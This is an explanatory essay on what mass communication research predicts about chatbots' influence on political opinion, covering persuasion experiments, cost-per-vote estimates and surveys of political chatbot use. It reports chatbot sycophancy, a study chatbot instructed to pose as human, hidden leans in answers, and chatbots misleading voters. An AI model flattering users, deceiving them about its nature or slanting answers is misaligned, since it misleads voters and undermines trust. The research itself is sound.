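# What mass communication research predicts about chatbots as persuaders

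## What mass communication research studied, and how a chatbot differs

Mass communication means sending one message from one source to a large audience, as when a newspaper prints a front page or a network airs the evening news. The field that studies it took shape in the United States around the Second World War. Its main subject has been media effects, which are changes in what people know, think or do caused by a medium or its content. In 1948 the political scientist Harold Lasswell summarized the field's programme as a question: who says what, in which channel, to whom, and with what effect?

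A chatbot is a program that replies to questions and requests in ordinary language. The widely used ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which learn to produce text from very large collections of writing. One company runs each chatbot, which has the reach of a broadcaster but deals with people one at a time, in millions of separate, private conversations. Researchers developed their theories of media influence for newspapers and news broadcasts, so it is not obvious how much of that work applies to chatbots.

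### How strong researchers have thought the media are

In the usual textbook history, scholars between the two world wars mistakenly believed that propaganda was all-powerful, entering the public like an injection and making everyone react alike. Later writers named this the "hypodermic needle" or "magic bullet" theory. Then researchers started measuring the media's effects. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues studied an Ohio community during the 1940 presidential campaign and published the results as *The People's Choice* (1944). According to the historian Jefferson Pooley's summary in *The Plasticity of Social Knowledge* (2023), they found that few voters changed their minds and that the media rarely converted anyone and mainly reinforced what people already believed.

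That result became the core of the limited-effects model, the view that media mostly reinforce existing opinions and seldom change them. The same book proposed the two-step flow, the idea that media influence reaches most people through others who follow the media more closely. Lazarsfeld's team called these others opinion leaders, meaning that the people around them seek or follow their views on a subject.

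Lazarsfeld accepted that persuasion could work. In Pooley's account, his research bureau at Columbia University told client after client that media campaigns tend to fail on their own, that face-to-face appeals work much better, and that the two together may succeed. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the early work because it wanted to promote educational radio and, after war broke out in 1939, to learn how to counter German propaganda. These patrons were interested in short campaigns with a definite aim. The finding of "limited effects" applies to such campaigns and did not settle how reading the same newspaper for ten years affects someone.

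The story about naive predecessors can be traced to *Personal Influence* (1955), in which Lazarsfeld and Elihu Katz spent fifteen pages on the history of their field. Pooley (2006), in *Fifteen Pages that Shook the Field*, judges that nothing published before or since has done more to shape the field's idea of its own past. Pooley (2017), in *Wilbur Schramm and the “Four Founders” History of U.S. Communication Research*, calls the believer in magic bullets a strawman who made the Columbia work look scientific by contrast. According to Krcmar, Ewoldsen and Koerner, in *Political Communication*, most of the writers credited with the hypodermic model never explicitly argued for it, although it suited a period in which Freudians and behaviourists alike doubted how far people govern themselves. The psychologist Boris Sidis came close to the caricature in 1898, when he defined suggestion as the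 uncritical acceptance of an idea, followed by almost automatic action.

Lazarsfeld's generation measured particular campaigns and found their effects weak. They did not refute a general theory of all-powerful media, since hardly anyone had stated one. The textbook story that they did has nevertheless persisted despite criticism. *The Transformation of Mass Communication Theories in the Digital Media Age* (Almakaty, 2026), a review of ten media theories, still presents the two-step flow as a challenge to a "prevailing" hypodermic view. People can use this story to dismiss alarm about chatbots, or any new medium, by arguing that research proved similar fears about radio baseless, but the campaign studies don't support so broad a conclusion.

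Researchers returned to the idea of strong media effects in the 1970s, when they began looking for effects other than changed votes. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw's 1972 study of Chapel Hill, North Carolina, launched research on agenda-setting, the influence of media emphasis on which issues people consider important. An issue's salience is its prominence in a source's output or in a person's mind. In 1974, the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described a "spiral of silence," in which people who disagree with the opinion the media present as dominant grow afraid to speak, and their silence makes that opinion look even more dominant. George Gerbner's cultivation theory held that years of watching television gradually shape a viewer's picture of the world.

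Work of this kind underlies the powerful-effects model, the view that media can change opinion widely when they are repetitive, consistent and hard to avoid. The change in any one viewer can still be small. The pooled studies that Almakaty cites found small but statistically significant cultivation effects.

Gatekeeping research studies an earlier step, the selection of which information reaches an audience and in what form. The standard example is a newspaper editor who has several hundred agency reports and room to print a dozen.

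### How many people use chatbots

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in late September 2026 (*DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026), up from 900 million in late February (CTV News, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*). Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced on 28 October that the Gemini app had more than a billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). The app had passed a billion by 11 August, when SiliconANGLE published *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026).

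The two totals can't be added together, because one counts weekly users and the other monthly users, and many people presumably use both products. Both totals also count someone who asked for a soup recipe the same as someone who asked how to vote. For a theory of influence, the concentration of use matters at least as much as these totals. Rijo cites figures from the measurement firm Comscore for the prompts (the questions and requests users type) that Americans sent to seven assistants in June 2026. ChatGPT received 50% of them and Gemini 30%, compared with 70% and 17% in January. Comscore did not disclose its panel sizes, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but on these figures two companies were still answering about four in five of the prompts in June.

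### Whether "mass communication" still describes anything

Audiences of that size make chatbots look like a mass medium, but whether they are one depends on what "mass" means. In *The Necessary Evolution of Mass Communication Research in a Fragmenting Media Landscape*, Boukes, Metzger and colleagues (2026) debate whether their field should keep the term, redefine it or replace it. Mark Boukes, who edited the exchange, traces the dispute to the ambiguity of "mass", which can describe either the medium or its audience. He cites the YouTuber MrBeast, who has more than 440 million subscribers, as proof that mass audiences still exist, though he would welcome a better label.

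Miriam Metzger expects mass communication to last, whatever scholars call it, because people still want popular entertainment and shared experiences. She gave the same answer in 2001, when she and Steven Chaffee asked whether digital technology meant the end of mass communication. They did propose a new name, "media communication", to emphasise the means of communication instead of the audience. Metzger also thinks the theories need rebuilding, because AI undermines two assumptions behind most of them: that messages come from a centre, and that the audience is undifferentiated. Erik Bucy and Michael McDevitt defend the old concept, arguing that fragmented media still give the public a shared experience of confusion.

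R. Lance Holbert and Huma Rasheed would replace "mass communication" with "MEDIA communication", an acronym for audiences that are mediated, engaged, diverse and integrated. Mike Schmierbach thinks the field should never have adopted the word "mass". He argues that because researchers studied only media that counted as mass media, they had no comparison and cannot tell whether the mass character of a message makes any difference. He would compare media by their affordances, the uses their features permit. He leaves open whether a conversation with a machine counts as mediated communication.

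Larissa Leonhard notes that scholars have no agreed definition of a media effect and that most look for one during or soon after exposure. One of her counterexamples is a study of the legal drama *Suits*, in which applications to study law at a major German university rose after the show was broadcast. A questionnaire handed out after an episode would have missed this increase.

For chatbots, Schmierbach's complaint is the most useful of these because it replaces a quarrel over a label with a list of things to compare. The MEDIA acronym fits chatbots badly. Holbert and Rasheed chose "integrated" because members of today's audiences are in touch with one another, unlike the mass that the sociologist Herbert Blumer described in 1935, which consisted of anonymous individuals with no organisation or group feeling. People who consult a chatbot alone, with no idea what it tells anyone else, look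 much like Blumer's mass, except that they don't all receive the same message.

### Six differences between a broadcaster and a chatbot

A chatbot's user starts the exchange, usually with a question already in mind, whereas a broadcaster chooses the subject and the hour. Agenda-setting research assumed an editor who puts an issue in front of people who had not asked about it. Selective exposure, which means choosing sources that agree with what one already thinks, also works differently with a chatbot. Instead of buying a sympathetic newspaper, a user can word the question to make a sympathetic answer likely. Metzger argues in Boukes and colleagues that algorithms have replaced selective exposure with "selected exposure", in which software pushes content at a passive viewer. Her main examples are video feeds such as TikTok's, and her point applies poorly to a program that waits for a prompt.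 It may apply better in future, because OpenAI's September announcements included agents that take on ongoing responsibilities, and an agent that raises subjects unasked would be more like an editor.

Everyone who watches a news broadcast gets the same message. Classic studies assumed this, so a researcher could record the message, code its contents and compare the results with a survey of the audience. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, so two people who ask the same question get different wording and sometimes different facts. Its "message" on a subject is a distribution of possible answers, and the only way to measure that distribution is to ask many times, in the many ways that real users ask.

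Television is also more public than a chatbot. The viewer's family, a rival channel and a politician under attack can all watch the same report and object to it, whereas conversations with a chatbot are private by default. Metzger observes that people who receive individualised content often do not realise that others are receiving something different. In the spiral of silence, people judge the climate of opinion from media that everyone shares, and in the two-step flow, an opinion leader passes on and interprets what the media carried. Both theories assume shared content that people can talk about. Critics also need to see a claim before they can rebut it.

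The media theorist Denis McQuail counted one-way flow among the defining features of mass communication. This fits the finding that talk between people persuaded better than broadcasts did, because a friend can hear an objection and respond to it. A chatbot can also respond, so it fits both categories in Lazarsfeld's scheme, with the reach of a mass medium and some of the flexibility of a friend. But the ability to reply does not always help persuasion, because chatbots also show sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user. A chatbot that gives way at the first objection will reinforce the user's opinions, much as the limited-effects model predicts.

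Control is harder to compare, because a company is in charge in both cases. An editor can read an item before publication and stop it. A chatbot's developer influences the model's general tendencies, mostly through standing written instructions and post-training, the stage after a model has learned from text, when the developer shapes how it answers. No editor then checks each answer before it reaches the user. Gatekeeping theory describes editors, who decide on individual stories and can explain those decisions later. Another firm may also be involved, since some build products on the same models and add their own instructions. Rijo reports that this kind of traffic through Google's models more than quadrupled in a year.

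Finally, a developer can change a chatbot for all its users at once, by replacing the model or editing its instructions, and can do so in a day. To change the editorial line of a national press, somebody would have to persuade many owners and newsrooms, and readers would probably notice. On 9 October 2026, as Rijo notes, Google withdrew two of the three Gemini models available to free accounts, and gave no reason on its help pages. People who had relied on those two models were then getting their answers from a different one, whether or not the content changed. Cultivation theory described effects that built up slowly from a television system that broadcast much the same stories year after year, so it doesn't readily account for a source that its owner can replace overnight.

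### One tax proposal, two forms of influence

Suppose a government proposes a higher tax on large inheritances. Four million people watch a television report that opens with a farmer who fears having to sell the family's land and gives the expected revenue two minutes later. By the next morning, the finance ministry has complained, a rival channel has interviewed a farmer who will owe nothing, and anyone can time the report to show how much of it went to each point.

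Over the following month, four million people ask a chatbot about the proposal. One asks whether her mother's flat is worth enough for the tax to apply. Another needs a summary for a class. A third writes that the tax is theft and wants arguments to use on his brother-in-law. The answers differ in length, tone and content. Suppose every statement in them is true, but in a large sample, seven in ten mention forced farm sales and only three in ten mention the expected revenue. Nobody could detect this from a single conversation, because it is ordinary for a short answer to mention farms and leave out revenue.

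If a broadcast report turns one viewer in a hundred against the tax, and a chatbot's answers turn one user in a hundred against it on average, each has moved 40,000 people. The report's influence comes from a text that anyone can replay, while the chatbot's comes from how often it gives certain answers, which can be seen only by sampling them.

The average can also be misleading. If the chatbot mostly agrees with whoever is typing, 60,000 wavering opponents of the tax might become firm, and so might 60,000 wavering supporters. The net change would be zero, although 120,000 people had shifted and the two camps were further apart. A broadcast can polarise its audience too, but it has to use the same words for everybody.

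### Instructed, leaning and informing chatbots

People who argue about chatbots and public opinion often have different situations in mind. In one, somebody has instructed the chatbot to persuade. For example, a campaign against a proposed inheritance tax could instruct a commercial model to talk users out of supporting the tax, and put it on a website. This situation most resembles the propaganda that Lazarsfeld's patrons paid him to study, because the sender has a goal and can check whether the messages served it.

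The chatbot may also lean without anyone having told it to, as in the farm example. The lean might come from the text the model learned from, from post-training choices that had nothing to do with taxes, or from sycophancy, and the developer may not know about it. Agenda-setting and cultivation are the better guides here because neither requires a sender who intends the effect.

A chatbot that simply informs, with no consistent tilt in what it includes, still has media effects. A woman who learns from it that her mother's flat falls far below the threshold for a tax may stop opposing the tax. The chatbot has then changed her opinion, though nobody would call it manipulation.

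The difference between informing and leaning toward one side is a matter of degree, because a two-hundred-word answer has to leave most things out and no formula settles which omissions are neutral. Persuasion is easier to identify when a chatbot has been instructed to persuade, at least for anyone who can read the instructions, and easier to study, because an experimenter can write them. But such an experiment measures how persuasive a chatbot can be when instructed to be, not how much its answers to everyday questions change people's views. The effect of everyday answers could be much smaller per conversation but occur in far more conversations.

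## The case that chatbots will change few minds

The limited-effects model began as an observation that campaigns convert few people. Joseph Klapper, a researcher from Lazarsfeld's circle at Columbia, offered an explanation in *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960), and most of it applies to chatbots. Skeptics of chatbot persuasion can also cite decades of field experiments and a direct comparison between a chatbot and campaign advertising.

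### Why messages mostly reinforce

Klapper thought that a message has to pass through several filters before it can change anyone's mind. People tend to seek out messages they agree with (selective exposure), so a campaign's audience largely agrees with it already. When people do encounter unwelcome messages, they interpret them to fit what they believe (selective perception). In 1947, Eunice Cooper and Marie Jahoda described how many prejudiced readers missed the point of cartoons that mocked a bigot named Mr. Biggott. Klapper added the influence of family, friends and organisations, which tend to share a person's views and discourage straying from them. The usual result is reinforcement, meaning that most people keep their existing views and hold them a little more firmly.

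All of this can happen with a chatbot. A user who expects to dislike the answer can avoid asking the question. Another can get a balanced account of the inheritance tax and remember only the half he liked.

Klapper did expect the media to change minds when the filters were not working, for example on a new issue, where people had no opinion to defend and their friends had none to enforce. This exception matters for chatbots because voters ask them about unfamiliar local contests.

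For a few decades, American television weakened selective exposure. Three networks showed the evening news at about the same hour, and people with no interest in politics watched because little else was on. *A New Era of Minimal Effects?* (Bennett and Iyengar, 2008) argued that cable television and the internet had ended this. Uninterested people could now avoid the news, and interested people could choose news that matched their politics. The uninterested had been the easiest to persuade, since they had few settled opinions, and they were no longer watching. Bennett and Iyengar therefore expected the media to go back to mainly reinforcing existing opinions.

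Chatbots make it even easier than cable did to avoid political news. Someone can use one every day for a year, for recipes and spreadsheets, and never read about politics, while a newspaper reader would have to skip the front page to do that.

In 2010, R. Lance Holbert, R. Kelly Garrett and Laurel Gleason replied to Bennett and Iyengar that reinforcement is itself a media effect, and an important one if it turns a lukewarm supporter into a firm one. They also argued that people seek out agreement more than they avoid disagreement, so their preference for congenial news does not shut out the other side. Their third objection, the most awkward for sceptics about chatbot persuasion, was that people who seek out information tend to be motivated to think about it, and psychologists have found that opinions formed with more thought last longer. Bennett and Iyengar had treated choice as a barrier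 to persuasion, but it may also make the messages people choose more effective, and chatbot users choose almost everything they read by asking for it.

### What campaigns achieve in the field

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), by the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, estimates how much campaigns change people's votes. Kalla and Broockman combined 40 earlier field experiments, in which campaigns had contacted some voters at random and left others alone, with nine new ones. Their best estimate of the average effect of this contact on whom Americans vote for in a general election was zero.

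Much of this contact was personal, including visits from canvassers. These campaigns failed even though canvassers, like chatbots, can answer objections. Kalla and Broockman attribute the failure largely to party loyalty, which determines nearly everyone's choice by the end of a general election.

They did find that contact had some effect when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign had worked unusually hard to identify persuadable voters. Contact also had an effect when it came long before election day and the result was measured immediately, but that effect faded. Contact was more effective in primaries and ballot measures, where voters cannot simply follow a party label.

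Research on advertising also finds small effects. *Don’t Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites an experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues that showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months. The ads had small effects on turnout, detectable only because the sample was so large. Allcott and colleagues removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election and found no effect on political knowledge, polarisation, turnout or opinions of the candidates. In a large pooled analysis of commercial advertising, spending 1% more on ads typically raised sales by about 0.1%.

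### Reception and acceptance

A campaign can fail because nobody noticed it or because nobody believed it, and a field experiment that finds an average effect of zero cannot tell these apart. John Zaller separated them in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In his account, a person must first receive a message, meaning that it reaches her and she takes it in, and must then accept it:

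**chance of change = chance of reception × chance of acceptance once received**

Zaller multiplies the chance that a person receives a message by the chance that they accept it, so a brilliant argument that reaches nobody has no effect. The formula also helps explain who changes their mind. People who follow politics closely receive most messages but know enough to reject those that clash with their views, while people who ignore politics would accept many messages but receive few. People in between can therefore be the most likely to change. To use invented numbers, a close follower with a 90% chance of receiving a message and a 5% chance of accepting it has a 4.5% chance of changing. Someone who ignores politics, with chances of 10% and 50%, has a 5% chance, and someone in between, with 50% and 30%, has a 15% chance.

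Most research on AI persuasion measures only acceptance, because researchers pay participants to read a message or hold a conversation. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to measure both steps in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. Their first experiment, in December 2024, had about 5,200 participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Some watched an unrelated video for comparison. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing that immigrants living in the United States illegally should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge local residents. The researchers chose this video because it had been unusually persuasive in earlier studies.

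The remaining participants exchanged messages with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had instructions to argue for the same policy using advice that Kalla and Broockman had developed for door-to-door canvassers: listen, show compassion, anticipate objections, and try another approach if the first one fails. It told half of these participants that it was an AI and posed as a human with the other half. The conversations were short, with the median participant typing about 100 words and reading about 260.

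The conversation and the video worked about equally well. In Chen and colleagues' rounded figures, each raised support by roughly 13 percentage points immediately, an effect that shrank to about 5 points after five weeks. On the tuition question alone, both effects were larger, and the chatbot's was 15.5 points at first and 6.9 points five weeks later. The chatbot was no more persuasive when it pretended to be human.

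Few campaign ads last three minutes, so in March 2025 the team ran a second experiment with real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds and a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This time they measured only the immediate effect. The chatbot moved 20% of participants on immigrants' tuition, and the ad moved 19%. The chatbot did somewhat better than the ad in arguing against a higher minimum wage (12.5 points to 9.7) and worse on which restrooms transgender people may use (6 points to 10). Across the three issues, the chatbot and the ads tied on the share of people who ended up on the advocated side, and the ads did slightly better on a five-point scale of agreement.

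Both experiments used forced exposure, meaning that participants had to take in the message whether or not they would have chosen to. In Zaller's terms, reception was close to 100%, and the researchers were measuring acceptance. To measure reception, they bought adverts on Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, that invited people to talk to the chatbot. The first adverts reached 14,523 accounts and drew 650 clicks, and 55 people typed at least one statement.

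The team then offered a dollar to anyone who would have a conversation with the chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw this offer, 248 took the survey, and well over half of those typed nothing to the chatbot. Only 73 people, less than 1% of those who saw the offer, made two or more statements. If each of those conversations had the full five-week effect of 5 points, the offer would change about 44 minds for every 100,000 people who saw it.

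### The cost of a changed mind

Chen and colleagues also estimated what a campaign would pay per vote by each method. Their main estimates are $48 to $74 for the chatbot and $100 for an ad. They measured opinions rather than ballots, so a "vote" here means one additional person who supports the policy. The paper has since appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*, and *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) gives the published range as $48 to $75. Whether the chatbot is cheaper depends on how the team treated the two methods.

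Campaign professionals told Chen and colleagues that unskippable YouTube ads cost about $50 per thousand views in the 2024 election, or five cents a view. The team then asked 12 experts how much of the video's experimental effect would survive if it ran as such an ad, with nobody telling viewers to pay attention. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. Chen and colleagues used the 1% figure, which cuts the effect from 5 points to 0.05 points, or one person persuaded per 2,000 views. At five cents a view, persuading that person costs $100.

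They made no such reduction for the chatbot, so they assumed that it would persuade one person in 20. Each conversation cost them $3.68 when they recruited people through Meta adverts without paying them to take part, so persuading one person would cost about $74. They acknowledge both assumptions as limitations, and they found that people recruited through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than the Prolific participants did.

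The last column of this table is this reference's own calculation. It applies the experts' median of 14% to every method.

| Method | Cost of one view or conversation | Cost per vote, Chen and colleagues | Cost per vote if every method keeps 14% of its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad | $0.05 | $100 | $7 |
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta adverts | $3.68 | $74 | $526 |
| Chatbot, Meta adverts offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 | $377 |
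| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | $341 |

When the two are treated equally, the chatbot goes from somewhat cheaper than the ad to about 50 to 75 times more expensive. The exact percentage doesn't affect that ratio. If a view and a conversation are equally persuasive, the ratio depends only on their prices, which are cents for a view and dollars for a conversation.

The chatbot's effect should arguably be reduced by less than the ad's, because a person who clicks on an advert and types out an opinion is paying attention, whereas someone waiting for a YouTube video to start may not be. But even if the chatbot keeps its whole effect, its cost of $48 to $74 is still far more than the ad's $7. The ad becomes more expensive only if it loses about 98% or more of its effect, which is close to the most pessimistic expert's estimate. The $7 figure may also be too high. The experts were estimating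 the effect one day after viewing, so applying their percentage to a five-week effect counts some of the fading twice.

Of the $3.68 spent per conversation, about five cents went to running the model and the rest to finding someone willing to talk. Cheaper models would therefore save a campaign almost nothing. More persuasive models would help more, and *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that newer models outperform campaign ads in survey experiments. But doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness would only lower the cost of persuasion from $526 to $263.

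A campaign can also reach only a limited number of people this way. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would gain about 5,500 votes. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the one-dollar offer to 130 million American adults would gain 57,000 votes, and they suspect this is too high because people respond more readily to a university than to other advertisers. They estimate that a month of YouTube ads would reach 42 million people and gain 21,000 votes even with the ad's effect cut to 1%, or 294,000 votes at 14%.

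### Attention and demand

Simon and Altay argue more broadly against alarm on the same basis. They think generative AI influenced the 2024 elections much less than familiar causes such as politicians' willingness to lie, though commentators had predicted that it would upend those elections. In their view, the main limit is voters' attention. AI makes political messages cheap to produce, but voters already ignored most of the messages they received and have no more time than before.

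They also argue that a larger supply of falsehoods will have little effect unless people want more of them, because the internet was full of falsehoods before 2022 and the people who read them mostly went looking for them. People are also not especially gullible. Altay's pooled analysis with Jan Pfänder, which covers more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, found that people tell true news from false quite well and are more likely to doubt a true story than to believe a false one.

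Simon and Altay accept that mass persuasion sometimes works. Almost everyone believed the news of Queen Elizabeth II's death because they trusted the journalists reporting it, who all agreed. Good arguments can persuade too, and Simon and Altay cite experiments in which talking to a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories and worries about vaccination. But the participants in such experiments were paid to talk to the chatbot. Simon and Altay also cite a 2024 survey in which 27% of people trusted generative AI for news and information about politics, and only 7% used it for that.

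This argument is convincing for floods of fake articles, which have to compete for attention with everything else online. It is less convincing for chatbots, because a person who asks a question is already paying attention and wants the answer. How many minds chatbots change therefore depends a good deal on how many people ask them about politics, and the 7% figure comes from a time when far fewer people used chatbots for anything.

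### How many people ask chatbots about politics

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, surveyed 2,499 eligible voters in the four days after Britain's general election of July 2024. *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports that 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of all eligible voters, had used a chatbot before the election to look into politics or current affairs. But when the institute asked instead where people had got political information over the previous four weeks, only 9% named chatbots, compared with 54% for television and 29% for internet search.

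Verasight's *Few Americans use large language models to get political information* reports a September 2025 survey of 1,000 US adults, in which 53% said they never used these models to inform themselves about politics. Another 14% used them for this several times a week, and 10% once a week. The title fits the 53%, but about a quarter of adults asked a chatbot about politics every week, which is a sizable audience for a product less than three years old. By 2026 about half of American adults used chatbots, and around 42% of those users said they used them to search for information, according to Pew Research Center figures in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026).

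Surveys depend on people remembering what they asked chatbots. Records of real conversations avoid that problem, and they make political use look much smaller. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* uses data that Anthropic released on American conversations in April and May 2026. Politics made up about half a percent of them and ranked 66th among 189 topics, level with home furnishing. Nearly half of the political requests led to an explanation, and more than a fifth led to an analysis or a summary. Only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation.

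The surveys and the records can both be right. Someone who asks one political question in every 200 conversations counts as a political user in a survey, but politics makes up only half a percent of her conversations in the records. The analyst conceded to a reader that the data don't show how many different people were asking, and that Claude's users may not resemble other voters.

Elections raise the political share of chatbot conversations. In eight states that held primaries in May, the share rose from about 0.4% in April to 0.5% in May, while in 22 states with later primaries it barely changed. Free Systems estimates that a primary raises the share by about 20%, and guessed that the November midterms would bring the national share to about 0.7%.

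Even a voter who asks a chatbot might have learned the same things elsewhere, so the chatbot's media effect is only the difference between its answer and what she would otherwise have found. Luettgau and colleagues tested this with 1,147 people in Britain, who researched two of four issues (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy) with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by almost the same amount, though the chatbot users finished about 10% sooner.

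The result should reassure anyone who feared that chatbots would leave people misinformed, although "the same amount" is a little too strong. Doing research improved people's judgement by 0.26 on the team's scale, and the estimated difference between chatbot and search was 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. The team had decided beforehand to treat any difference within 0.05 of zero as negligible, so the data don't rule out a difference that matters, in either direction.

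The experiment also shows that looking things up can change opinions as well as knowledge. Participants moved towards progressive views on the issues they had researched, about as much with a search engine as with a chatbot. A supporter of limited effects can reply that the information changed participants' minds and the chatbot was just one way to get it. That is fair as long as the chatbot's answers resemble what a search would have found.

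In a further trial with 1,711 people, the team instructed GPT-4o to be persuasive or sycophantic, and neither version changed people's beliefs more than the ordinary one did. This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, whose persuasive chatbot had a clear effect. One possible reason is that the persuasive version in the British trial argued for a side picked at random, so shifts in opposite directions may have cancelled out in the average.

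### When nobody has to be lured into talking

Campaigns have kept trying to start conversations themselves. In the 2026 midterms, some used AI to text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes systems that can hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. A Republican strategist says in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) that in nearly all cases a person writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies.

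Texting reaches people without an advert or a click, but most still don't answer. A partner at one texting firm, Vector Political, told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. He also said that 5 to 10% of people respond, which may be consistent with the first figure if the firm texts the same people repeatedly. During Wisconsin's Supreme Court race, a group supporting the candidate Chris Taylor sent AI-assisted texts to more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided, and just over 10,000 responded, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. That is 0.9%, nearly the same as the share of people who had a real conversation after seeing the one-dollar offer on Meta.

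If each of those 10,000 conversations had been as effective as Chen and colleagues' were after five weeks, Taylor would have gained about 500 votes. She won by a large margin (Deseret News, 2026). So far, AI texting fits the limited-effects case quite well. It may be worth buying in a close race, depending on the cost per text, but few people are willing to listen to it, as with every earlier kind of campaign contact.

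The better reply to the limited-effects case is that people already use chatbots. Nobody pays ChatGPT's billion or so weekly users to open it. When one of them asks about a tax or a candidate, the advertising that made up nearly all of Chen and colleagues' $3.68 is unnecessary. That leaves five cents of computing, the same as the cost of one view of a YouTube ad. On the assumptions in the last column of the table, the chatbot's cost per vote would fall from $526 to $7, the same as the ad's. A campaign can't buy conversations at that price, but the company that runs the chatbot already has them, and so would anyone who found a way to influence its answers.

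American voters consulted chatbots in 2026. NPR describes Adam Johnson, a 40-year-old graphic designer in West Virginia, who spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. When he hesitated to explain his guiding principles, ChatGPT replied that it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could research the candidates using criteria he chose. He then told it that he usually votes Republican but not for Make America Great Again candidates, and later that he leans left on refugees. But the day before the election, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported that chatbots were recommending candidates and getting facts about voting wrong.

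Part of this still looks like the reinforcement Klapper described. Johnson called ChatGPT "a people pleaser", and Rafael Batista, who studies the social effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might select information that pushes people further in the direction they were already leaning. They would come away more confident without having learned much. But a voter like Johnson can also change his vote without changing his opinions, if he learns that a candidate he had overlooked agrees with him about refugees. Luettgau and colleagues found that 40% of British voters who had used chatbots for political information felt some influence on their voting intentions, though for most of these the influence was encouragement to vote.

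A reader of the Free Systems analysis suggested that answers may have more effect when people ask for them, because people tend to ask about things they are unsure of. This is close to Holbert's objection to Bennett and Iyengar. It also fits the accounts of several voters who told NPR that they relied on chatbots for minor races with little news coverage. In such a race, a voter may have no prior opinion of the candidates and no friends pressing them to vote a certain way. If it is a primary or a nonpartisan contest, they also have no useful party label to go by. Klapper expected persuasion to work in those conditions, and Kalla and Broockman found that it often does, so their average effect of zero for general elections is a poor guide to what a chatbot could do in these races.

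## The case that chatbots will change many minds

Lazarsfeld's election research started the limited-effects tradition, but he and the sociologist Robert Merton also wrote one of the clearest accounts of how propaganda succeeds, the 1948 essay *Mass Communication, Popular Taste and Organized Social Action*. They thought that American media seldom changed people's basic attitudes, but they named three conditions that make propaganda effective: monopolization, canalization and supplementation. A chatbot comes closer to meeting these conditions than radio did.

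### Lazarsfeld and Merton's three conditions

Monopolization means that nobody presents the opposing view. Dictatorships achieve this by force, but Lazarsfeld and Merton saw something like it in the United States during the Second World War, when hardly anyone broadcast arguments against the war effort. In an ordinary election, by contrast, each party's propaganda largely cancels the other's.

Canalization means steering an attitude or habit that people already have. Advertisers do this when they sell a particular toothbrush to people who already brush their teeth. Overcoming a deep prejudice is much harder, and Lazarsfeld and Merton warned against assuming that the methods that sell toothbrushes will also change prejudices.

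Supplementation means backing up the broadcast with personal contact. Lazarsfeld and Merton gave the example of Father Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest with a large radio following in the 1930s. His followers also met in small local groups to discuss his speeches and his newspaper. Lazarsfeld and Merton thought this combination worked far better than radio alone would have. They also thought the media usually seemed weak because the three conditions rarely occur together.

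A chatbot has a monopoly only during the conversation, when no rival can interrupt it as one would in a televised debate. Afterward, the user can hear the opposite view from a relative. Canalization is easier for a chatbot to achieve. A radio speaker has to guess what listeners care about, whereas chatbot users often say so in their first message. A chatbot instructed to argue against an inheritance tax could talk about farms to someone who grew up on one, and about paperwork to someone who hates forms.

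Chatbots differ from radio most in supplementation. Coughlin needed a network of volunteers to hold the conversations, while a chatbot holds them itself. But his local groups also gave people neighbours who agreed with them and would notice if they stopped coming. A chatbot provides the discussion without that company or social pressure.

### Repetition and dependence

In *Return to the Concept of Powerful Mass Media* (1973), Noelle-Neumann argued that researchers had underestimated the media because their experiments left out three things: ubiquity, meaning that the media are everywhere and hard to avoid; cumulation, the way effects build up as messages recur over months and years; and consonance, the degree to which the messages people meet all point the same way. If every outlet gives much the same account, selective exposure can't protect people, because they can't find an account that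 suits them better.

An experiment that shows someone one message once removes all three. This objection applies to nearly every chatbot experiment so far, so these experiments could understate the effect of everyday use. The objection assumes that chatbots are consonant, which is a separate question.

In *A Dependency Model of Mass-Media Effects* (1976), Sandra Ball-Rokeach and Melvin DeFleur argued that the more a person relies on a medium for information, the more likely it is to change what that person thinks, feels or does. They defined dependency as a relationship in which one party needs another's resources to satisfy its needs or reach its goals. They expected people to become more dependent on a medium when it serves more of their needs, and when their society is going through conflict or rapid change.

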